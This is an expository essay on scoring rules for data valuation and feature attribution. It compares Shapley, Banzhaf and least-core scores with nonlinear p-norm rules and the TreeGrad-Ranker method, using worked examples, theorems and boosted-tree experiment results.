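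The other condition guarantees the best choice for every k. It requires each example to have a fixed weight wᵢ, and a coalition's value to depend only on its total weight:

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ_{i ∈ S} wᵢ)

where f is any increasing function. The game can contain strong interactions, because f may be a threshold. For instance, a kernel classifier labels a test case by a weighted vote of the training examples, so it gets the case right if the votes for the correct label outweigh the others.

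This works for a single test point, but an example can have a different weight for each test point, so the condition may not hold for the whole test set. Suppose examples 1 and 2 are near-copies, as are examples 3 and 4. The model gets test point A right if it trains on example 1 or 2, and test point B right if it trains on example 3 or 4. A correct answer is worth 1 on A and 0.9 on B. Both test-point games meet the condition. In their sum, examples 1 and 2 score 0.5 each, and examples 3 and 4 score 0.45 each. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring examples keeps 1 and 2, for a total value of 1, but keeping one example from each pair would give 1.9. The Shapley scores still add up correctly, but they are no longer a good guide to which examples to keep.

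Symmetry is enough to cause this failure. Examples 1 and 2 are interchangeable, as are 3 and 4, so any symmetric rule gives equal scores within each pair. Unless all four scores are tied, the two highest-scoring examples are copies of each other. The egalitarian least core gives all four a score of 0.475, so the developer has to choose at random.

Wang and colleagues tested Data Shapley with logistic regression on datasets in which they flipped some labels. They estimated the scores from 40,000 evaluations and compared the sets Data Shapley chose with 50,000 random sets of each size. On clean data, the chosen sets were at best slightly better than the average random set. When many labels were wrong, they were about as good as the best random sets, or better. This supports using Data Shapley to remove bad data more than to choose among good data. Wang and colleagues measured performance on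 the same validation data they used to compute the scores, so the results may overstate performance on new data.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to predict whether the scores will work: after estimating the Shapley scores, a developer can fit a function of the form f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ) to the coalition values already computed. They made 200 versions of each dataset with up to half of the labels flipped, and found that selection was good when the function fit well but hard to predict when it fit poorly. They are less confident about comparing fits between datasets from different fields. They also give an upper bound on the misfit, based on how similar v is for similar training sets, but it is so loose that it allows more than half of the variance to go unexplained even for an additive game, which the function fits perfectly.

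### Duplicates and coverage

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) shows that duplicates can make selecting examples by score arbitrarily bad. For any k, there is a nearest-neighbour problem in which the k examples with the highest Shapley scores achieve only about 1/k of the value of the best k examples, even though more data never hurts and each example adds less as the training set grows. Leave-one-out scores and sampling in proportion to Shapley scores fail in a similar way.

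Greedy selection avoids duplicates by adding whichever example helps most, given those already chosen. In games where adding data never hurts and has diminishing returns, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

Fixed scores also come with a guarantee in such games if no example is too easy to replace. The paper measures this by the curvature

κ = 1 − minᵢ [v(N) − v(N without i)] / v({i})

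If every example adds at least 80% as much value to the rest of the dataset as it would have alone, κ is at most 0.2. If some useful example has an exact copy, κ is 1. The table shows what share of the best possible value the k highest-scoring examples are guaranteed to reach.

| Curvature κ | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

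These are lower limits, and the methods can do far better. When κ is 0, the game is additive and both methods choose the best set. The higher guarantee for leave-one-out therefore doesn't show that it works better. Developers can reduce the curvature by removing near-duplicates or by scoring groups of similar examples instead of single ones.

The guarantees also assume diminishing returns, which often fail when there is little data. For example, a classifier that has to find a boundary between two classes on a line gives every case the same label if it has seen only one class. The first example from the other class lets it draw a boundary, and can therefore add a lot. The paper proves that this effect fades in a simple version of the problem. If the training set already contains m random examples, the largest increase in any example's marginal contribution as more data is added averages at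 most 4/m, or 0.04 for 100 examples. In experiments with logistic regression and a small image classifier, departures from diminishing returns also shrank as the pool of data grew. Scores should therefore be more reliable for additions to a large and varied dataset, although a larger dataset may also contain more duplicates.

Another result in the paper covers methods that decide in advance which coalitions to evaluate, whether their scores are linear or nonlinear. One example is solving the least core from a random sample of coalitions. Suppose the method must choose k of n examples after nk evaluations, with k at least 6 and n at least k². For any such method, there is a game in which it averages at most 6, while greedy selection reaches the best possible value, k, with no more evaluations. With 10,000 examples and k = 100, greedy selection reaches 100 and the other method still averages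 at most 6. The games in this proof are unusual, because one wrong example can cancel the benefit of a right one. Greedy selection does better in them because it can use earlier results to decide what to evaluate next.

### More values than scores

A game on n players with v(∅) = 0 is defined by 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which a scoring rule reduces to n scores. With ten players, 1,023 numbers become 10. A linear rule therefore has a large null space, the set of games in which it gives every player 0. For the Shapley value, this space has 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions, or 1,013 for ten players. According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution*, linearity makes the null space excessively large, and this null space is responsible for the results of Bilodeau and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues.

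Like a linear rule, a nonlinear rule has to reduce all of a game's values to n scores. If its scores change continuously with the game, it must also give some different games the same scores. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology. According to the theorem, any continuous function that assigns a list of n numbers to each point on the surface of a ball in n + 1 dimensions assigns the same list to some pair of opposite points. So for any game v, any n + 1 independent ways to alter it, and any size of alteration, some combination w of those alterations has that size and gives v + w and v − w the same scores. A discontinuous rule could avoid this by interleaving the digits of all the values into a single long number, but nobody could use such a number as a measure of importance.

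Whether two games get the same scores depends on the scoring rule. In the running example with three training points, the egalitarian least core gives (1, 1, 0) for both the whole-test-set game and an additive game in which points 1 and 2 each contribute 1. Training on point 2 alone is worth 0 in the first game and 1 in the second, and the two games have different Shapley scores. In the earlier example with the near-copies Y and Z, the game has the same Shapley scores (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6) as the additive game with those contributions, but the two games have different least-core scores.

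Linearity adds its own restriction. If a linear rule gives every player 0 in some game, adding any multiple of that game to another game leaves the scores unchanged. We can therefore list in advance what the scores leave out, but the rule can't keep different information in different games. For a developer who wants only the best training set of size k, a nonlinear rule can identify that set in every game by giving 1 to each of its members and 0 to every other player.

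No linear rule can always identify the best set of k examples when there are n ≥ 4 examples and k is between 2 and n − 2. There are then more than n + 1 sets of size k, so the rule's null space includes a game w in which these sets don't all have the same value. The rule gives every example a score of 0 in both w and −w, although the best sets in w are the worst in −w. Linear rules are enough for k = 1, where scoring each example by its value alone identifies the best one, and for k = n − 1, where leave-one-out identifies the one to drop.

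So linearity limits how well scores can select data, but the nonlinear rule that avoids this limit isn't much use as an importance score. The developer has to find the best set before computing the scores, and start again for a different k. Two identical examples can also get different scores, which violates symmetry. A more practical nonlinear rule would have to keep some of the advantage over linear scores without searching every possible training set.

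## Nonlinear scores designed for ranking

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, published in August 2026 by Weida Li, Zhuanghua Liu, Yaoliang Yu and Bryan Low, proposes nonlinear rules whose only purpose is to rank players. The rules also give up efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to a total, because a ranking doesn't need it. The paper cites earlier experiments in which other semivalues ranked players better than the Shapley value did.

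### Adding players in ranked order

The paper judges a ranking by its inclusion AUC (area under the curve). The players join one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and the inclusion AUC is the sum of the values along the way:

AUC = v(first player) + v(first two players) + … + v(N)

In the running example with the whole test set, training point 1 is worth 1 alone, points 1 and 2 are worth 2 together, and point 3 never matters. The ranking 1, 2, 3 gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, the best possible. The ranking 2, 1, 3 gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and 3, 2, 1 gets 2. The Shapley scores, (3/2, 1/2, 0), produce the best ranking. The egalitarian least core gives (1, 1, 0), so points 1 and 2 tie, and its ranking gets 5 if point 1 comes first or 4 if point 2 does.

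Finding the best ranking is hard in general because n players have n! rankings, but it is easy in an additive game. The first player's contribution counts in all n terms of the sum, the second player's in n − 1 terms, and the last player's in only one. Swapping two neighbours to put the larger contribution first therefore raises the total, so the best ranking sorts the players by contribution, from largest to smallest. Any rule that gives each player its own contribution in an additive game produces this ranking.

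### Semivalues and the least core as approximations

For games that are not additive, the paper interprets the usual scores as replacing v with an additive game that resembles it, then ranking the players as if the replacement were exact. This interpretation applies to every semivalue.

If every player other than i joins a coalition independently with probability t, player i's expected marginal contribution to that coalition is a semivalue called the weighted Banzhaf value. With t = 1/2, all coalitions are equally likely and the result is the Banzhaf value. With t = 1 it is the leave-one-out score, and with t = 0 it is what the player adds alone. Every other semivalue is an average of these scores over different values of t. The Shapley value weights all t from 0 to 1 equally. It belongs to the family of Beta Shapley values, whose other members give more weight to some coalition sizes.

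Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 4 each alone and 12 together. Player 3 changes nothing unless both of the others are present, in which case it lowers the value from 12 to 4. If each of the others is present independently with probability t, player 3's expected marginal contribution is −8t². Its leave-one-out score is −8, its Banzhaf value is −2 and its Shapley value is −8/3.

The semivalues are the only rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry, consistency and monotonicity. Consistency means, as it did for the least core, that a player who adds a fixed amount to every coalition scores that amount without affecting the other players' scores. Monotonicity means that a player who never lowers the value of a coalition can't get a negative score, and a player who never raises it can't get a positive one. Many semivalues satisfy these properties, and Li and Yu found in *Robust Data Valuation with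 Weighted Banzhaf Values* that no single one was best across their experiments, either for detecting mislabelled examples or for ranking examples consistently when training involves randomness.

The Banzhaf value gives each player's contribution in the additive game that best fits v by least squares, with all coalitions weighted equally. For other semivalues, the weights depend on coalition size. Their scores can differ from the best-fitting contributions, but only by the same amount for every player, so both rank the players the same way.

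The least core also fits an additive game, though it treats errors in the two directions differently. It limits how far the scores may underestimate any coalition to e. Because efficiency fixes the total, this also limits how far they may overestimate a coalition S, to

e + v(N) + v(∅) − v(S) − v(N without S)

Apart from e, this is what S and the remaining players gain by working together. The more they gain, the more the scores can overestimate S. In the game for test point B, point 1 alone is worth 0 but scores 1/2, even though e is 0. The paper treats this extra allowance as an obstacle to a good fit and removes it by giving up efficiency.

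### Equal Shapley scores and different best rankings

An additive approximation can lose information needed to find the best ranking. The paper proves this for the Shapley value in Theorem 4.1. With at least three players, the possible rankings fall into two or more groups. For any game and any one of these groups, adding a suitable game in which every player's Shapley value is 0 leaves the scores unchanged but puts all the best rankings in that group. With four or more players, the proof's construction puts each ranking in its own group, so any ranking can become the only best one.

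The running example shows how this happens. The altered game below adds 2 to the value of every training set that contains exactly one of points 1 and 2.

| Training set (point 3 never matters) | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither point 1 nor point 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Point 1 only | 1 | 3 |
| Point 2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley scores are (3/2, 1/2, 0) in both games. But in the altered game, adding point 2 after point 1 lowers the value from 3 to 2, so it is better to add the useless point 3 before point 2. The ranking 1, 3, 2 gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and the ranking by Shapley scores gets 7.

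The paper's other argument against linearity is a pair of four-player games found by random search. Ranking players by their Shapley scores gives the highest possible inclusion AUC in each game, but the lowest possible in the sum of the two games.

| Game | Shapley scores of players 1 to 4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −3.67, −0.33, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
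| Sum | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

The Shapley rankings get 10 in the first game and 9 in the second. The ranking for the sum gets −15 in each game, or −30 in total, while the ranking 4, 2, 1, 3 would get a total of 0. The rankings for the two games disagree almost completely, so adding the scores cancels most of the differences between players and produces an order that fits neither game.

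The paper takes this as a warning against adding scores from different games. But calculating the Shapley value of the summed game directly gives the same bad ranking, so defining one game from the start, as Yan and Procaccia advise, wouldn't help here. The Banzhaf value, which is also linear, does better on this example. It gives players 1 and 3 a score of 1.875 in the summed game and players 2 and 4 a score of −0.625. Depending on how one breaks the ties, its ranking gets between −7 and −2, much closer to the best possible 0.

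### The p-norm rules

The new rules fit an additive game to v without requiring the scores to add up to anything. For a chosen number p, they find the scores x and the constant b that minimise

Σ_S |v(S) − b − x(S)|^p

where the sum runs over all coalitions and x(S) is the total score of the members of S. A larger p gives more weight to large errors. For p = ∞, the rule minimises the largest error. If several sets of scores fit equally well, the rule chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, as the egalitarian least core does.

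In the earlier game with the harmful third player, players 1 and 2 score 4 each for every p above 1. The score of player 3 depends on p:

| p | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of player 3 | −0.8 | −2 | −3.45 | −4 |

Player 3's four marginal contributions are 0, 0, 0 and −8. With p = 2, the score is their average. With a small p, the three zeros dominate and the −8 has little effect. With p = ∞, the score is halfway between 0 and −8.

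Theorem 4.3 states that for every p above 1, including ∞, the rule satisfies symmetry, consistency and monotonicity, and that adding a constant to v doesn't change the scores. With more than two players, the rule is linear only if p = 2, when it is the Banzhaf value. For a finite p, this is because the best fit must satisfy a condition for each player. If we raise the sizes of the errors on the coalitions that contain the player to the power p − 1 and keep their signs, the results must add up to 0. With p = 2, the errors themselves add up to 0, so adding the best fits for two games gives the best fit for their sum. With p = 5, the condition applies to fourth powers, and the fourth power of a sum is not the sum of the fourth powers.

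With p = 1, consistency fails. Suppose player 1 is worth 3 alone, player 2 is worth 2 alone, and the two together are worth 1. The best fit is then scores of (0, 0) with any constant b from 1 to 2. A new player 3 who adds 1 to every coalition should score 1. But (0, 0, 0) with b = 2 fits just as well as (0, 0, 1), and the rule chooses (0, 0, 0) because its sum of squares is smaller. This can happen because the first two players' scores don't determine b, so player 3's whole contribution can be included in b instead of in player 3's score.

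The p-norm rules also miss the best ranking in the altered running example. With only two players, the best fit for every p above 1 leaves four errors of equal size and gives the Shapley scores. By consistency, adding the useless point 3 doesn't change these scores, so all these rules give (3/2, 1/2, 0) in both the original and the altered game. The egalitarian least core gives (1, 1, 0) in the original game and (3/2, 1/2, 0) in the altered one, but it still ranks point 2 above point 3 in the altered game.

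### The experiment with boosted trees

The paper tests whether the nonlinear rules rank better than linear ones in practice, using expected-prediction games from boosted-tree models with five trees and 100 inputs from each of 12 public datasets. The six nonlinear rules are the p-norm rules with p = 1.5, 2.5, 5, 10 and ∞, and the egalitarian least core. The eleven linear rules are the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, including the Shapley value.

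The best nonlinear rule has a higher average inclusion AUC than the best linear rule on 10 of the 12 datasets. The 5-norm alone beats all the linear rules on 8. The table shows the three datasets with the largest gains, one with almost no gain, and the two where the best nonlinear rule does worse.

| Dataset | Best nonlinear | 5-norm | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 33.68 | 33.50 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
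| Jannis | 27.27 | 27.27 | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| Letter recognition | 2.59 | 2.48 | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| Credit | 3.38 | 3.29 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| Spam | 26.74 | 26.74 | 26.67 | 26.83 |
| Eye state from brain activity | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.44 |

Picking the best rule in each family after seeing the results makes the comparison harder to interpret. A user could do the same, because checking a ranking requires only n values of v, but would first have to compute all the scores and would have no reason to exclude the linear rules.

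Comparing each nonlinear rule with the Banzhaf value avoids this problem and shows that nonlinearity by itself is no advantage:

| Nonlinear rule | Datasets out of 12 on which it beats the Banzhaf value |
|---|---|
| 1.5-norm | 1 |
| 2.5-norm | 11 |
| 5-norm | 11 |
| 10-norm | 8 |
| ∞-norm | 4 |
| Egalitarian least core | 5 |

The 1.5-norm is as nonlinear as the 2.5-norm, yet it almost always does worse than the Banzhaf value. Giving large errors somewhat more weight than least squares does seems to help, but not if only the largest errors matter. The paper doesn't explain why, and the pattern may not hold for other kinds of game, since all the games in the experiment come from tree models. The paper motivates the inclusion AUC partly by the valuation of training data, which the experiment doesn't test.

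The nonlinear rules also require more computation. The linear scores in the experiment are exact even for models with 81 features, because they can be computed for each tree and summed. On the six datasets with more than 30 features, the paper approximates the nonlinear scores from 1,000 sampled coalitions per feature, or 81,000 for the largest model. This is practical when each coalition's value requires only running a trained model. If the players were 1,000 training examples, sampling at the same rate would require training a million models.

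Sampling is also simpler for a linear rule. Li and Yu estimate a player's weighted Banzhaf value by drawing random coalitions and subtracting the average value of those that exclude the player from the average value of those that include the player. Each coalition helps estimate every player's score, and the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of players. The paper on p-norm rules gives no comparable guarantee for its sampling budget.

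### Following the gradient

If the aim is a good ranking, one can also search for it more directly. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, do this for decision trees. They consider two measures of a ranking. The insertion metric is the inclusion AUC divided by the number of features. The deletion metric is the average value as features join in the opposite order, starting with the lowest-ranked, and here a lower number is better. Their method optimises neither metric itself. It looks for a set S with a large value of

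½ [v(S) − v(N without S)]

so that the features in S raise the prediction and the others lower it. They report that a set of this kind tends to go with good results on both metrics.

The method gives each feature i a probability zᵢ of being known, starting at 1/2. It then calculates how fast the expected value of the objective rises with each zᵢ. At the starting point, these rates are the Banzhaf values. The method raises the probabilities of features with positive rates, lowers the others, and repeats the calculation at the new point. Each feature's score is its average rate over all the steps.

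In the game with the harmful third player, the first step gives the Banzhaf values, (4, 4, −2). With the step size that Li and colleagues use, the probabilities immediately move to 1 for players 1 and 2 and to 0 for player 3, and stay there. From then on, a player's rate is the average of two marginal contributions, one to the other members of the chosen set and one to the other players outside it. Player 1 adds 8 to player 2 and 4 to player 3, so its rate is 6. Player 3 adds −8 to players 1 and 2 and 0 on its own, so its rate is −4. After 100 steps, the scores are (5.98, 5.98, −3.98).

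Each score is a weighted average of the feature's marginal contributions, as in a semivalue, but the weights depend on the game, which makes the rule nonlinear. Li and colleagues prove that the rule still satisfies symmetry and monotonicity, and that a feature that always contributes the same amount still gets that amount as its score. They also show, by the same kind of argument as for data selection, that in the worst case linear scores are no better than chance at identifying which of two sets has the higher objective.

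They tested the method on nine datasets against nine Beta Shapley values, the Banzhaf value and a greedy search. For single decision trees, they report that it does significantly better on the insertion metric and is competitive on the deletion metric. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that it does significantly better on both. They also find that the Beta Shapley value with the best insertion result often doesn't have the best deletion result, so comparing rules by inclusion AUC alone can favour a different rule than comparing them on both metrics.

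The computation still depends on linearity. When the probabilities are fixed, the rates are linear in the game, so the program can add them up over the leaves of a tree. Each calculation therefore takes time proportional to the number of leaves and involves no sampling. This efficiency matters because even a model with few trees can have many leaves. One of the boosted models in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, trained with the number of trees set to five, has over two million.

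Like the p-norm rules, the method cannot distinguish the original game from the altered one in the running example. The rates are 3/2, 1/2 and 0 at every step in both games, because the effect of points 1 and 2 on each other cancels when the objective subtracts the value of the remaining players.

### Rankings and shares

Inclusion AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but dividing a payment also requires their sizes, so a good inclusion AUC is little evidence that scores are suitable as shares. In the running example, scores of (100, 1, 0) have an inclusion AUC of 5, the same as the Shapley scores.

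Rescaling the scores to the right total can give a player less than it contributes. The Banzhaf values in the game with the harmful player, 4, 4 and −2, add up to 6, although the three players together are worth 4. Suppose a fourth player joins who adds 1 to every coalition. Its score is 1, so the scores now add up to 7, while the four players together are worth 5. Multiplying every score by 5/7 leaves the fourth player with about 0.71 instead of 1. The p-norm rules avoid this problem only if their scores are not rescaled.

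The best ranking can also be unfair, because it can place identical players at different ranks, which violates symmetry. The same conflict arises in data selection. Suppose players 1 and 2 are identical datasets, worth 1 whether a buyer has one or both, and player 3 always adds 0.9. The ranking 1, 3, 2 gets 1 + 1.9 + 1.9 = 4.8, the highest possible. This order suits a buyer deciding what to buy next, but paying suppliers by it would treat two suppliers of the same data differently.

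Like the least core, the ∞-norm rule violates marginality, which is a drawback for explanations. In the game with the harmful player, suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 8 together instead of 12, and all three players are worth 0 instead of 4. Player 3 still adds 0, 0, 0 and −8, so every semivalue gives it the same score as before. The ∞-norm rule raises its score from −4 to −2.67. A developer who compared the two models by these scores would wrongly conclude that the feature had become less harmful.
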